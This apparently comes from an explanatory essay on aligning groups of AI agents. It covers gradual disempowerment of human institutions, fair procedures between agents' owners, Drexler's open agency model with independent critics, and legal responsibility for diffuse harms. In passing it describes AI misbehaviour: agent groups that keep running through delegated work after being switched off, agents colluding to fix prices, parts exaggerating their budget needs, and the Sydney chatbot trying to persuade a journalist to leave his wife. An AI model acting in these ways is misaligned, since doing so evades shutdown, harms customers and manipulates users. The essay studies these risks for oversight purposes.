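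It is reasonable to look for groups that might have become agents before deciding how to treat them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring networks for stable, closely connected clusters of agents that can solve problems none of them could solve alone. This would detect a capability rather than a goal, but it would show investigators which groups to test for goals. They add that whoever needs to stop a group must also be able to find and stop the work its members have delegated to other agents. Otherwise, the group might carry on after its owner thought they had switched it off.

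### Human institutions

The widest target is the set of institutions in which the agents work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and payments to workers are about 60%. People can also influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But if AI does most of the work, companies and governments will need people less, and both kinds of influence may weaken.

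This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and nobody was trying to take power. The economy wouldn't need a goal of its own either. It has produced coffee and houses because people had money to spend on them. If AI-run companies did most of the spending, it could just as easily produce things people have no use for.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that fixing one institution may put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income. The households are better off, but they now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their work for its revenue. If the government stops listening to them, they have less power to object.

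Countries rich in natural resources may offer a precedent. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit says that such countries tend to be less democratic because their governments need their citizens less. Filan mentions Norway and Australia as exceptions. Kulveit replies that a country that has good institutions before it finds oil may be able to keep them. If so, it would be better to strengthen democratic institutions before AI does most of the work than to wait until people have lost their bargaining power.

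Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They would also consider limiting what AI systems can own. They call the larger task "ecosystem alignment" and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for it. An institution is much harder to align than a model, because no one can test changes on a copy of an economy, and it is not clear what it would mean for something so large to serve the interests of each person in it.

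Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the scenario includes many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that hold it back, although people who see themselves losing influence may organise and resist. Expectations can also change the outcome. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI will disempower people could likewise produce the political movement that prevents it.

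Jedlička overstates the case in saying that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario has no meaningful opposition. They do ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they give only reasons why resistance might fail, not evidence that it usually would, so the outcome is more open than their scenario suggests. Jedlička's paper offers little reassurance either, since it also warns that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expectation of advanced AI.

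### Whose values should a group serve?

All of these targets raise the question of whose interests should count when the agents work for different people. One obvious answer is to have the group maximise the sum of its owners' interests, perhaps weighted. A market already does something like this, giving more weight to the interests of the rich.

But maximizing a weighted total can lead to very unfair decisions. Suppose companies A and B share ten hours of computing time, and every hour is worth 1 to whichever company gets it. If the companies have equal weights, every division of the hours scores 10, including one that gives B nothing. If A's weight rises to 1.01, giving A all ten hours scores 10.1, more than any other division. No choice of weights makes five hours each score higher than every other division.

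Ngo therefore suggests that members of a coalition agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of a formula for adding up their interests. For example, A's agent could divide the hours into two schedules and let B's agent choose between them. A's agent then has a reason to make both schedules attractive, and neither agent has to trust what the other says about its needs. Many decisions are harder to divide than computing time, but a procedure that gives the losers little reason to cheat has a practical advantage.

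A fair agreement between the owners is still not enough, because a group of agents can serve all its owners while harming other people. If two sellers' agents agree to keep prices high, both sellers gain and their customers pay more. Customers benefit when the sellers remain in a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller's temptation to undercut the other keeps prices down. A group should therefore answer to its members' owners through a procedure they accept, but within limits that protect everyone else. Owners can't be relied on to set those limits, so regulators and courts have to.

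Leaving conflicts unsettled is risky too. Kulveit gives the example of Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. People usually treat this as a clear case of misalignment, although Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging and the journalist may well have wanted the sensational story he got. When instructions conflict and nobody has said which should prevail, almost any behaviour is aligned with what someone asked for or wanted. In a team of agents, members may also resolve the same conflict in different ways.

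### Is one coherent goal safer?

A single goal would solve some of these problems. If one agent controlled both companies' queries and wanted to maximize their total profit, it would choose moderation, because that yields a total of 6 rather than 5 or 2. People would also know which goal to change if the system behaved badly. But if that goal were mistaken, every part of the system would pursue it and none would work against it. Agents that fix prices together, for example, have a coherent goal, but their customers would be better off if they stopped cooperating.

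In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler prefers to divide the work into separate roles. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a limited budget and schedule. People supply the goal and can change it as the work goes on. The same powerful model could fill several of these roles. Drexler thinks this arrangement would make imperfect alignment less dangerous, because people could inspect the plans and no single agent would both make a plan and carry it out.

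How much safety this adds depends on how different the critics' mistakes are. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one harmful plan in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 10%. Drexler therefore asks for diverse, independent critics, but a company could easily be tempted to save money by using the same model three times.

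A reader of Drexler's essay objected that the system could be misaligned even if every agent in it were mostly aligned, because of strong pressure to obtain a larger budget. If parts that exaggerate their needs receive more money, the system may grow steadily more expensive even though no part has that goal. Fixed budgets help only if whoever sets them can recognise an exaggeration.

Coherence makes a system better at pursuing whatever goal it has, so it is valuable when the goal is good and people can still change it. A team of coding agents with a month to fix a list of bugs is probably safer with a clear common goal, because its members are less likely to undo one another's work or lose track of a safety rule. For a group with its own money and an open-ended task, independent critics and short, limited assignments are worth keeping even at some loss of efficiency.

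### Responsibility without a goal

Suppose a hospital also uses the shared database, and the flood of queries delays a patient's test results. No agent aimed to cause the delay and the pair had no harmful goal, but someone should still be held responsible for it. If a dam bursts because of a careless design, the engineers are to blame even though the dam has no goals.

The right alignment target is whatever we should change to stop the harm. This may differ from who is responsible, which depends on who could have foreseen the harm and done something about it. For example, a fine imposed by the database operator may be the best way to stop the flooding, even though much of the blame may belong to A and B if they knew what their agents were doing.

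If either company had stopped alone, its profit would have fallen from 1 to 0 and its rival's would have risen to 5. That partly excuses each company for not stopping alone, at least before anyone else was at risk, but it doesn't excuse hiding the problem from the operator or lobbying against a fine. Once the operator knows about the flooding, it has less excuse than either company, because it could end the problem with one rule.

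Critch describes a much graver case, in which two countries, hoping to deter attacks, each build a system that detects them and automatically retaliates with everything the country has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, people watch the screens but have orders to retaliate, and the result is the same. Neither country wanted the war, but both chose to rely on a threat that one false alarm could set off, and their leaders would be responsible for that choice.

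Investigators may struggle to find out who contributed to a harm when thousands of agents took part. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Investigators could then use tamper-proof records to trace the harm back through the chain of agents.

This would show who owned which agent, but not how to divide the blame among a thousand owners who each did very little. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists diffuse accountability as an ethical problem and liability for the harm as a separate governance problem. Investigators should also look beyond the owners. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) separates failures in the agents' interactions from failures in governance practices. In the database example, an operator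 that ignored a month of complaints would have failed at governance, however the agents behaved.

Existing law may not cover the harm. In Critch's story of the production web, the companies sell so many cheap goods that courts that judge competition by its benefits to consumers find no grounds to act against them. If the law also required proof that someone intended the result, the lack of a harmful goal would make a case even harder to win. Lawmakers could remove the need to prove intent by making companies liable for foreseeable damage from the agents they run.

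The company would also still be responsible if its team of agents turned out to have a goal of its own. A dog has goals, but its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone.
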